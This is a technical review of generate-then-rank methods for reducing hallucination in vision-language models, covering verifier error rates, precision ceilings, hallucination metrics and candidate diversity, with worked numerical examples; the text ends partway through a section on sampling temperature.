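# Generate-then-rank systems for reducing hallucination in vision-language models: candidate diversity and verifier reliability

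## What a generate-then-rank system does and how hallucination is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. VLMs hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent statements that the image contradicts or does not support, such as mentioning a bench when the photograph has none. A generate-then-rank system is one way to reduce these errors without retraining the model that writes the answers. It samples several answers to the same question, scores them and returns one. It can fail because none of the sampled answers is correct, or because the ranking selects a wrong one when a correct one is available. Most of the experiments on images use open models with 3 to 78 billion parameters, and much of the theory comes from work on text alone, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

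### One question, five answers

In an invented example, a photograph shows a shelf with five red mugs and three green ones, and the question is how many more red mugs there are than green. The model that produces answers, called the generator, samples each word with some randomness, so repeated runs on the same image and question give different text. Five runs give a candidate pool of size N = 5. A second model, the verifier, then uses the image and question to score each candidate between 0 and 1.

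| Candidate | Red mugs counted | Green mugs counted | Final answer | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.57 |

Candidate 2 also mentions a kettle beside the mugs, and there is no kettle.

A selector is any rule that picks one answer from the pool. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score, here candidate 2. Majority voting ignores the scores and returns the most frequent final answer, here 3, which is wrong. A perfect selector would have answered this question correctly because the pool contains the correct answer. Coverage, also called pass@N or oracle accuracy, is the share of questions whose pool contains a correct answer. It limits the accuracy of any selector that must return a candidate from the pool. A verifier that accepts wrong candidates imposes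 a further limit, the precision ceiling, which drawing more candidates does not raise.

### Where the selectors came from

Majority voting and best-of-N with a trained verifier both come from text-only work on mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned a generator for two passes over the training problems and sampled 100 solutions to each. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time they sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved on fine-tuning alone by about as much as using a model 30 times larger would have.

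Two details of that set-up also matter for images. First, the generator was trained for only two passes because more training made its solutions too alike. Its accuracy on a single guess kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell. Second, solutions that reached the right number through flawed reasoning, like candidate 2 above, were marked correct, so the verifier learned partly from false positives.

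A verifier that gives one score to a whole answer is an outcome reward model. *V-STaR* (2024) uses the name "outcome-supervised reward model" and traces it to Cobbe and colleagues. Their verifier predicted after every token whether the final answer would be correct, which worked better than predicting only once at the end. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each reasoning step, and a rule such as taking the mean or the minimum combines the step scores. A PRM could give candidate 2 a lower score for "six red mugs" even though its final number is right, provided the PRM can count the mugs.

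Majority voting needs no verifier at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled *m* chains of reasoning, discarded everything except the final answers *a₁ … aₘ*, and returned

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

Voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of the language model PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the sample (normalised for length) gave 74.1%, so using the model's own confidence did not help. The method assumes that correct chains agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. That assumption fails in the mugs example, where two candidates share a misreading and a third reaches the same number through a subtraction error. Wang and colleagues point out that voting also needs answers from a fixed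 set. Two captions of one photograph almost never match word for word, so a vote over captions first needs some measure of whether they agree.

### Three kinds of error

People use "hallucination" loosely, and the mug example contains three distinct errors. The kettle is an object mentioned in the answer but absent from the image. "Six red mugs" is a false visual premise, meaning a wrong statement about the image on which a later reasoning step depends. The third error is the wrong final answer, 3. Any of these can occur without the others. Candidate 2 reaches the right number despite misreading the image, and candidate 3 reads the image correctly but gets the subtraction wrong.

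Researchers measure different types of hallucination in different ways. Caption metrics count mentioned objects that are absent from the image, step-level judges check for false premises, and reasoning benchmarks score final answers. A fall in one measure is therefore weak evidence of a fall in another.

### Counting objects that are not there

The standard caption metric is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined in two versions, one per object and one per caption:

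$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Their example is a photograph of a woman talking on a phone. One captioning model wrote that she was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. The caption mentions three objects, but the bench is not in the photograph, so its CHAIR-I is 1/3 and its CHAIR-S is 1. Another model wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which scores 0 on both metrics. Across the two captions, CHAIR-I is 1/5 and CHAIR-S is 1/2.

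CHAIR determines which objects are present by combining the object labels in the COCO image collection with the objects people named in their captions of the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone inflated the hallucination rate, because annotators label things that captioners leave out, and vice versa. The metric covers only 80 types of object and their synonyms. A survey, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), describes an alternative called ALOHa, which uses a language model to extract objects from the caption and so isn't limited to a fixed list. CHAIR also ignores attributes, counts and positions, so it doesn't penalize a caption that calls a plastic boat wooden.

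The larger weakness is that CHAIR doesn't measure what a caption leaves out. Suppose annotators list four objects in the photograph of the woman: a person, a phone, a handbag and a car. The caption "a woman outdoors" scores a perfect 0 on both versions of CHAIR, but its recall, the share of annotated objects it mentions, is only 1/4. The caption about the phone has a recall of 2/4. A low CHAIR score reported without recall may only mean that the model has described very little. This is a particular problem for ranking systems, because a selector that prefers candidates with the fewest absent objects will tend to choose the ones that describe the least.

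Published scores show the effect clearly. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked five VLMs for "a brief description" of COCO images. InstructBLIP averaged 7.5 words and had a CHAIR-S of 3.4%, while LLaVA averaged 90.7 words and had a CHAIR-S of 62.7%. Asking LLaVA for "a short caption" instead cut its average to 64.3 words and its CHAIR-S to 32.7%. Length doesn't fully explain the differences between models, since MiniGPT-4 wrote longer descriptions than LLaVA (116 words) and had half the CHAIR-S. But a CHAIR score means little without the prompt and the caption length.

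Li and colleagues proposed a replacement, POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether there is a car in the image, half of them about absent objects. This removes the influence of length, but a model can simply agree. mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 96% of the questions and was right on 53% overall, close to chance.

### Truthful answers and helpful ones

The tension between saying little and saying false things also exists outside captioning. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam et al., 2025) introduces PROVE, a benchmark of 10,600 open-ended questions about images with very detailed human captions. It converts each caption and each model response into a graph of objects, attributes and relations. It then measures helpfulness as a form of recall, the share of the reference answer that the response recovers, and truthfulness as a form of precision, the share of the response that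 the caption's graph or the image supports.

Across 12 models, the correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness scores was only 0.1. GPT-4o was the most helpful at 57.9 and scored 85.7 on truthfulness. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much weaker model by most standards, was more truthful at 87.3 but less helpful at 50.5. In the InternVL2 family, increasing model size from 2 to 26 billion parameters raised helpfulness from 52.2 to 54.6 and lowered truthfulness from 83.7 to 82.2.

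The near-zero correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness is better evidence that the two are almost unrelated, at least among these models from 2023 and 2024, than that there is a trade-off between them, as Prabhu and colleagues claim. The truthfulness score is also less reliable, with a correlation of 0.57 with human judgement, compared with 0.81 for the helpfulness score. Either way, selecting responses for one quality may not improve the other.

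### How often current models hallucinate

Newer and larger models still hallucinate. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of systems on 2,170 image questions and found hallucinations in 25.8% of responses from GPT-5.1, 27.7% from GPT-5.2 and 32.2% from Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these came from questions the models should have refused to answer, on which GPT-5.1 failed 82% of the time. On questions about objects, their attributes and their relations, the three models' rates were 21.5%, 22.5% and 27.3%, respectively.

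These figures are probably too high. The automatic metric behind them caught about 90% of the hallucinations that human annotators marked but agreed with the annotators on only 74% of responses, so most of its mistakes were false alarms. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is under two points on 2,170 questions and could well be due to chance, though Zhou and colleagues read it as a sign that training for complex reasoning weakens a model's visual grounding. Newer models are now in use.

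*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports CHAIR-S on COCO images for the smaller open models that most ranking experiments use. Before the study's own training, the rates were 36.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 33.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 29.6% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, so roughly a third of captions named something that was not in the image. The captioning models of 2018 had rates between 7.4% and 17.7% on a standard COCO test set, but they wrote single short sentences, so the comparison is a poor measure of progress.

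Pang and colleagues also measured how often people notice hallucinations. Participants detected 70% of the hallucinations in descriptions by the LLaVA-OneVision model before further training. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the model's accuracy rose, but participants detected 60% of the remaining hallucinations. If this holds more widely, human labels are an imperfect standard for training or testing a verifier.

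### Accuracy as indirect evidence

Much of the evidence for generate-then-rank systems comes from benchmarks that score only the final answer. MathVista contains mathematics problems about charts, diagrams and other pictures. MMMU contains college-level questions with images from many disciplines, and MathVision uses illustrated problems from mathematics competitions. A selector that raises accuracy on these benchmarks is useful, but it may do so without reducing hallucination.

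A model may not need the image to answer a question correctly. *Lost in Perception* (2026) tested five models on PhysUniBench, a physics benchmark with figures, but withheld the figures. The models still answered between 28% and 44% of the questions correctly, either from the wording or by guessing. Correct answers reached this way don't show what a model saw in an image.

Models that do describe the image can also describe it wrongly and still answer correctly. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, split chains of reasoning into perception steps and inference steps, and had Claude 4 Sonnet judge whether the image supported each perception step. They ran ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on three benchmarks that test perception:

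| Benchmark | Unsupported perception steps | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 78.7% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 55.3% |

The benchmark with the fewest false premises also had the lowest accuracy. Models compared on a single benchmark showed a similar pattern. Of four 7-billion-parameter models on MMVP, OpenVLThinker had the highest accuracy (50.7%) and the largest share of unsupported steps (11.8%), while MM-Eureka was lowest on both (30.7% and 6.9%). The sample is small, the four models all derive from the same model, and the judge's agreement with human annotators was moderate, at 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But Uppaal and colleagues also had the models rewrite perception steps that a detector had flagged. Three models then improved on both measures. OpenVLThinker's share of unsupported steps fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, but its accuracy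 also fell, from 50.7% to 47.7%.

Wrong answers are ambiguous in the same way, because they can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning. On VisReason, a benchmark of visual reasoning in everyday scenes, *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) attributes about 90% of mistakes to perception and reasoning errors combined, with formatting errors among the rest. Most of the reasoning errors came from applying the wrong rule or inventing an inference, and few came from miscalculation. A selector could remove many of these reasoning errors without correcting any misreadings of the image.

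Accuracy still gives some evidence of whether a selector reduces perception errors. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) attributed most failures of Vision-R1, a reasoning VLM, to perception errors. A selector that fixed well over half of such a model's failures would almost certainly have to correct some of these errors, but a gain of two or three points could come entirely from better reasoning.

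## Why success depends on both the candidates and the selector

The probability that a generate-then-rank system answers a question correctly is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{the selector returns one} \mid \text{one exists})$$

Over a whole benchmark, the first factor is coverage, and drawing more candidates never lowers it. The second factor often falls as the pool grows, because the pool gains wrong answers along with correct ones. A large rise in coverage may therefore raise the success rate very little.

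### High coverage with poor selection

The clearest measurements come from text-only mathematics. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to each of 128 problems from the competition-level MATH dataset. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They selected answers by majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest increase in success with any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing success by coverage gives the selector's success rate on problems with at least one correct candidate, which fell from about 0.49 to 0.42.

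*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) re-analysed the same samples and found that majority voting reached about 43% accuracy, while coverage reached 98%. Voting stalls because a correct answer that appears in 1% of samples counts towards coverage but almost never wins a vote. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that as N grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so accuracy approaches the share of questions for which that answer is right. With a 1-billion-parameter model and 256 samples per problem on MATH-500, coverage reached 0.88, while voting accuracy levelled off at 0.45 after about 64 samples. The gap was much smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K problems, where coverage was 1.00 and voting accuracy was 0.87.

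Brown and colleagues graded 105 chains of reasoning that reached the correct answer on GSM8K to check whether they were lucky guesses. Over 90% were valid, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved, so a better verifier would have had valid solutions to select. This is less clear for very weak models given many attempts. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solves 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts, and guessing probably accounts for a good part of that.

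Guessing matters at much smaller N in multiple-choice visual benchmarks. Random guessing among four options gives a coverage of 0.99 after 16 tries, so high coverage on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the model ever read the image correctly.

More sampling also does not by itself help a selector recognise a good candidate. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a family of tasks whose simplest case has two possible actions, one sound and one unsound. The generator proposes each action half the time, regardless of which is sound. A handful of samples will almost certainly include the sound action, but nothing in the pool indicates which one it is, so a selector that uses only the pool can do no better than chance. It needs another source of information, which could be a second look at the image if the question is about one.

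### A formula for verifiers that accept or reject

Iyengar derives an exact success formula for a simple kind of selector. For a single question, suppose each candidate is correct with probability *p*. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability *τ*, the true acceptance rate, and a wrong one with probability *f*, the false acceptance rate. The selector picks at random among the accepted candidates. If there are none it gives no answer, which counts as a failure. Two quantities then describe a single candidate:

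$$a = \tau p \qquad\qquad s = a + f(1-p)$$

Here *a* is the probability that the candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it, and *s* is the probability that the verifier accepts it, whether or not it is correct.

Picking at random among the accepted candidates is equivalent to shuffling the pool and returning the first candidate that the verifier accepts. The first candidate in the shuffled order gives a correct answer with probability *a*. The second matters only if the verifier rejects the first, so it contributes (1 − *s*)*a*, the third contributes (1 − *s*)²*a*, and so on. Adding the N terms gives

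$$S_N = a\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}(1-s)^i = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction *a*/*s* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. This share is the precision ceiling, and it doesn't depend on N.

The derivation assumes that candidates are independent given the question, meaning that whether one is correct and whether the verifier accepts it do not change the probabilities for the others. Separate samples from one model at fixed settings fit this assumption well. If a system writes each candidate after seeing the earlier ones, the candidates are correlated and need a different calculation. Best-of-N also has a ceiling, but that ceiling depends on how many of the very highest-scoring candidates are correct.

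Rearranging the ceiling shows which properties of the verifier matter:

$$\frac{a}{s} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{f}{\tau}\cdot\dfrac{1-p}{p}}$$

The ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio *f*/*τ*, so a verifier that rejects half of all correct candidates can still have a high ceiling if it accepts very few wrong ones. The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* is the number of wrong candidates per correct one, so the same verifier has a lower ceiling on harder questions.

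### A worked example

If the generator answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, then *a* = 0.32, *s* = 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.64. The table compares this verifier with one that accepts only 10% of wrong candidates and has a ceiling of 0.84.

| False acceptance rate | N | Coverage | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Gives no answer |
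|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

With the weaker verifier, going from 4 to 16 candidates raises coverage from 0.87 to almost 1 but success only from 0.60 to 0.64. Four candidates with the better verifier give 0.72, more than the weaker one reaches with any number of candidates. Reducing false rejections would help much less. If the weaker verifier accepted every correct candidate and still accepted 30% of wrong ones, its ceiling would rise from 0.64 to 0.69.

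At N = 1 the two verifiers have the same success rate, because falsely accepting the only candidate gives a wrong answer where there would otherwise be no answer. At N = 2 their rates are close, at 0.48 and 0.52. An experiment that used one or two candidates and measured only success could easily miss a difference that grows to 20 points.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this for verifiers that give scores. It shows that success at large budgets generally cannot be predicted from success at small ones, both for best-of-N and for sampling until the verifier accepts a response. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers improved a small Qwen model's results at a similar rate at first, but their gains then diverged.

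Dorner and colleagues derive the same precision formula for sampling until the first acceptance, which takes 1/*s* draws on average (2 for the weaker verifier in the table and 2.6 for the better one). They also analyze the choice of acceptance threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both *τ* and *f*. For example, a stricter verifier might accept 40% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. It would have the same ratio *f*/*τ* as the better verifier in the table, and so the same ceiling of 0.84, but it would need 5.3 draws on average to accept a candidate. Its success would be only 0.48 with 4 candidates and 0.81 with 16.

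This is one way the two limits interact. A larger pool makes a strict verifier practical, but strictness justifies the extra candidates only if it lowers *f* by a larger factor than it lowers *τ*.

### More candidates can mean more wrong answers

For hallucination, the columns for wrong answers and for no answer matter as much as the success rate. On a question with fixed *p*, the share of returned answers that are wrong is 1 − *a*/*s* for any N, which is 36% with the weaker verifier. Drawing more candidates makes the system answer more often, so the chance that a user receives a wrong answer rises from 0.18 at N = 1 to 0.36 at N = 16, even though the hallucination rate among returned answers stays at 36%.

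Whether this is a good trade depends on what the system is compared with. The system with 16 candidates is still a large improvement on a generator with no verifier, which would answer this question wrongly 60% of the time. Compared with a system that draws one candidate and gives no answer if the verifier rejects it, it gives twice as many correct answers and twice as many wrong ones.

The formula applies to any definition of "correct", but the values of *p*, *τ* and *f* depend on the definition. If a candidate is correct when its final answer is right, *S_N* is an accuracy. If a caption is correct when it names no absent object, the share of returned captions that are wrong is CHAIR-S. In tests by Pang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named an absent object in about a third of its captions, so *p* is about 0.67. A verifier with *τ* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3 for absent objects would reduce that share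 to about 16% if all images were equally hard. This result does not predict accuracy on reasoning questions, where the same verifier could have quite different error rates.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so putting an average *p* into these formulas gives results that are too optimistic. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half. Its coverage with two candidates is 1/2, but using the average *p* = 1/2 gives 3/4. The error can be large in practice. In Iyengar's analysis, the average solve rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH is 27%. If every problem had that rate, 10 attempts would give 96% coverage, but the measured per-problem rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

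*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) examines cases where VLMs answer from memorised patterns. Mean accuracy was 17.9%. If each attempt had that chance of being correct on every question, five attempts would give a coverage of about 63%, but the measured coverage was 26.6%. On average, the most common answer to a question made up 93% of its five runs, so resampling mostly repeated the same mistake.

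The precision ceiling is also lower when questions vary in difficulty. If half the questions have *p* = 0.7 and half have *p* = 0.1, the average *p* is still 0.4, but the weaker verifier from the table has ceilings of 0.86 and 0.23. These average 0.55, compared with 0.64 when all questions are equally hard.

In a mixture like this, the share of returned answers that are wrong does rise with N. With one candidate it is 36%, as before, because most accepted answers are to the easier questions. With many candidates the system eventually answers all the hard questions too, mostly wrongly, and the share rises to 45%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same tendency in text-only mathematics. It grouped problems by how many samples they needed before the verifier first accepted one, then had human experts regrade accepted solutions. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong was larger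 for problems that had needed more samples.

### When wrong answers carry a cost

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the precision ceiling on short programming tasks. They used the unit tests supplied with each task in two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, then checked the programs that passed against the much more thorough tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They counted a program that passed the first set of tests but failed the second as a false acceptance. Their set-up had no false rejections, so *τ* was 1.

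A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. For several of these models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so they could not have matched it with any amount of resampling.

Iyengar repeated the analysis on HumanEval+ in 2026 and found that the false acceptance rate rises with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result because the two use different denominators. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, while the ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model writes few wrong programs, and those few are more plausible. With invented values of *p*, a model that is right 90% of the time and has *f* = 0.31 would have 3% wrong programs among those that pass, compared with 12% for a model that is right 10% of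 the time and has *f* = 0.015. The error rates of a VLM's verifier therefore need to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are best when a wrong answer does harm. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task and scored 1 for returning a correct program, 0 for returning nothing, and a penalty of between 0 and 8 for returning a wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even though the score did not penalize extra attempts. With a penalty of 4, it was at most 5 for each of the four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

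Under the accept/reject formula, a best number of candidates between zero and infinity appears only because questions differ in difficulty. On a single question, *p* is fixed, so extra candidates increase correct and wrong answers in the same proportion and either always help or always harm. For the weaker verifier in the worked example, they help as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.8 times the reward for a correct one.

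Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard tasks, using values fitted to Llama-3.1-8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The language model solves 87% of easy tasks and 13% of hard ones on each attempt, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. With these values, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. Most tasks that reach a second attempt are hard, and 42% of the programs accepted then are wrong. On the third attempt the share rises to 58%, so if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

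The ceiling applies more generally than the finding that a few attempts are enough. For Code Llama and some other models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly, and the best number of attempts was much higher when penalties were low. There is also no agreed figure for how bad a hallucinated answer is compared with no answer, and it presumably differs greatly between a holiday photograph and a medical scan.

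### How often verifiers accept wrong answers

False acceptance rates can exceed 0.3 in practice. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language models judging MATH-500 answers. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. On a question with *p* = 0.4, those rates give a ceiling of 0.55, which is lower than the weaker verifier's ceiling in the worked example, even though the judges reject far fewer correct answers.

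Repeated checking is useful when the judges make different mistakes, but asking more judges did not help on this benchmark. At least six of the eight judges accepted the same third of the wrong answers, so a majority vote often confirmed the error. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised acceptance of correct answers to 95.5% and of wrong ones to 53.4%, which made *f*/*τ* slightly worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

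Even a low false acceptance rate can be too high for hard questions. If a generator is right 2% of the time and a verifier accepts every correct answer but only 5% of wrong ones, 71% of the accepted answers will be wrong. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studied a related problem, how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions, in text-only mathematics, code and formal proofs. A good allocation nearly doubled the share of problems solved on the hardest workload, but a 5% false acceptance rate removed almost all of that gain.

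Measurements on images are scarcer, and the available ones are not encouraging. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested VLMs as verifiers of answers to questions about medical images, across 30 model-dataset combinations. On average, they accepted 71.0% of incorrect answers. Even if such a verifier accepted every correct answer, its ceiling on a question with *p* = 0.4 would be 0.48, only eight points above returning a single unchecked answer. The rate of accepting incorrect answers may be lower in other settings, because medical images are a specialised domain and the models were checking their own answers.

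Stronger verifiers seem to help. *When to Rethink* (2026) used InternVL3 models of several sizes to give yes-or-no verdicts on initial answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. Larger verifiers generally led to higher final accuracy on three visual benchmarks. A lower *f*/*τ* would produce this result, but accuracy alone does not show which of the two rates improved.

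## How candidates are generated and how much they differ

A larger pool raises coverage only when the new candidates succeed on questions where the others failed. Candidates can be worded differently and still share a mistake. In the mugs example, candidates 4 and 5 both wrongly count six red mugs and three green ones. Candidate 3 reaches the same final answer through a subtraction error instead.

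"Diversity" can therefore mean different wording, different answers or different errors, and each has its own measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Needs the correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L overlap | Word sequences that two answers share | No |
| Disagreement rate | Whether the final answers in a pool differ | No |
| Normalised mutual information (NMI) | How well one final answer predicts another | No |
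| Correctness correlation | Whether two candidates are right on the same questions | Yes |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Whether two candidates choose the same wrong answer | Yes |

Coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, depends most on how strongly candidates tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. For voting, it matters most how often candidates give the same wrong answer, because a shared mistake often wins the vote and scattered ones rarely do.

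### Correlation and blocked questions

Let *Z* be 1 if a candidate is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let *Z′* be the same for a second candidate, and let *p* be their average accuracy. Their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[ZZ'] - p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The correlation between two candidates' correctness is 1 if they always succeed or fail together, and 0 if the result of one gives no information about the other. Two samples from one model are independent for a fixed question, as the success formula in the previous section requires. Across a benchmark they are correlated, because both tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. If the model solves question *q* with probability *p_q*, and *p* is the mean of *p_q* over the benchmark, the correlation equals the variance of *p_q* divided by *p*(1 − *p*).

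Suppose a model solves half the questions with probability 0.8 and never solves the other half. Its average accuracy is 0.4, and the correlation in correctness between two samples for the same question is 0.67. With four samples per question, it produces at least one correct answer on 50% of the questions, compared with 87% for a model that solves every question with probability 0.4. More samples would add almost nothing, because four are already enough to solve nearly every question the model can solve.

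Suppose a second model solves only items in the blocked half, each with probability 0.4. Its average accuracy is only 0.2, much lower than the first model's, yet two draws from each model together have a coverage of 0.80. The table also shows the success rates with the two verifiers from the previous section. Both accept 80% of correct candidates, but one accepts 30% of wrong candidates and the other 10%.

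| Pool of four candidates | Accuracy of one candidate | Coverage | Success, 30% false acceptance | Success, 10% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, equal difficulty | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One model, half the questions blocked | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Two draws from each of two models | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Adding a second model to the candidate pool helps much more when the verifier is good. The second model raises coverage by 30 points, but accuracy rises by only 5 points with the weaker verifier and 15 with the better one. On every question, half of the mixed pool comes from a model that can't answer it, so the verifier has more wrong candidates to reject.

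### Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning

*Diversity Matters* (Tong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much real VLM samples differ and how much voting benefits from the differences. It tested seven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters: four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Gemma-3-12B and Pixtral-12B. Each model answered each question 16 times on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MathVista, MathVision, MMMU, the more general MMStar, and two that cover diagrams and school science, TQA and ScienceQA.

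When the prompt asked for an immediate answer, the models mostly repeated the same answer, and voting usually gained less than one percentage point. With prompts for step-by-step reasoning, the gain averaged 2 to 4 points. Samples can diverge at more points when the model writes out its steps, and some of them correct a mistake.

Tong and colleagues also tried three rules that choose an answer by its style. One rewarded longer reasoning. Another counted "pivot" phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", which can mark a change of course. A third combined length, vocabulary, pivot phrases and vague words into one score. None consistently beat a single step-by-step answer. Tong and colleagues attribute this to errors in perception, since well-organised reasoning can't correct a misread image. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the same rules on text-only questions. The combined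 score is also a poor test of the idea behind it, because its published formula rewards shorter answers and more vague words, the reverse of the stated intention.

Their theorem says that the gain from voting shrinks as the predictions become more correlated. The proof uses a simple model of dependence. With probability *λ* all the predictions are copies of one another, so the vote is no better than a single answer, with accuracy *p*. Otherwise they are independent, and the vote has some accuracy *A₀*. The gain is then

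$$\lambda p + (1-\lambda)A_0 - p = (1-\lambda)(A_0 - p).$$

In this model, *λ* equals the correctness correlation, so the gain falls linearly as *λ* increases and reaches zero when every prediction is the same.

Real samples don't copy one another, so the formula predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. In the blocked-questions example, it predicts that a large vote could gain up to 20 points, but the vote can correctly answer only the unblocked half, a gain of 10. The theorem is also too strong in stating that voting on independent predictions approaches perfect accuracy whenever a single prediction beats random guessing. On a four-option question, a model that picks the right option 40% of the time and one wrong option 50% of the time beats chance, but the vote still settles on the wrong answer.

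The measurements support the general claim. Models with lower correlation and lower NMI gained more from voting, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Llama gaining most and Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral least. Larger models generally gained less, and they also make fewer mistakes for voting to correct. Size isn't the whole explanation, though, because Pixtral has only 12 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both measures settled after about 12 samples, so estimating them takes fairly little computation. Only NMI can be computed on new questions without an answer key, although Tong and colleagues suggest using both measures that way.

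All of these results concern accuracy. They don't show whether the winning answers described the images more truthfully.

### Lucky guesses look like diversity

MathVision was the exception, with a weak or even reversed link between correlation and voting gains. The seven models averaged about 31%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 22.3% on questions with five options, where guessing scores 20%. Tong and colleagues suspect that the models were often guessing, and voting on guesses doesn't improve accuracy even though they are nearly uncorrelated.

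Guessing also inflates coverage, as the previous section noted for questions with four options. On MathVision's five-option questions, 16 random guesses include the right answer 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). Coverage on a multiple-choice test should therefore be compared with this guessing rate, and open-ended questions are a much better test of whether more sampling finds real solutions.

### Temperature

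Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model always takes the most likely next word, so repeated runs give the same answer and generating four candidates is no more useful than generating one. Higher temperatures produce less likely answers and eventually nonsense.

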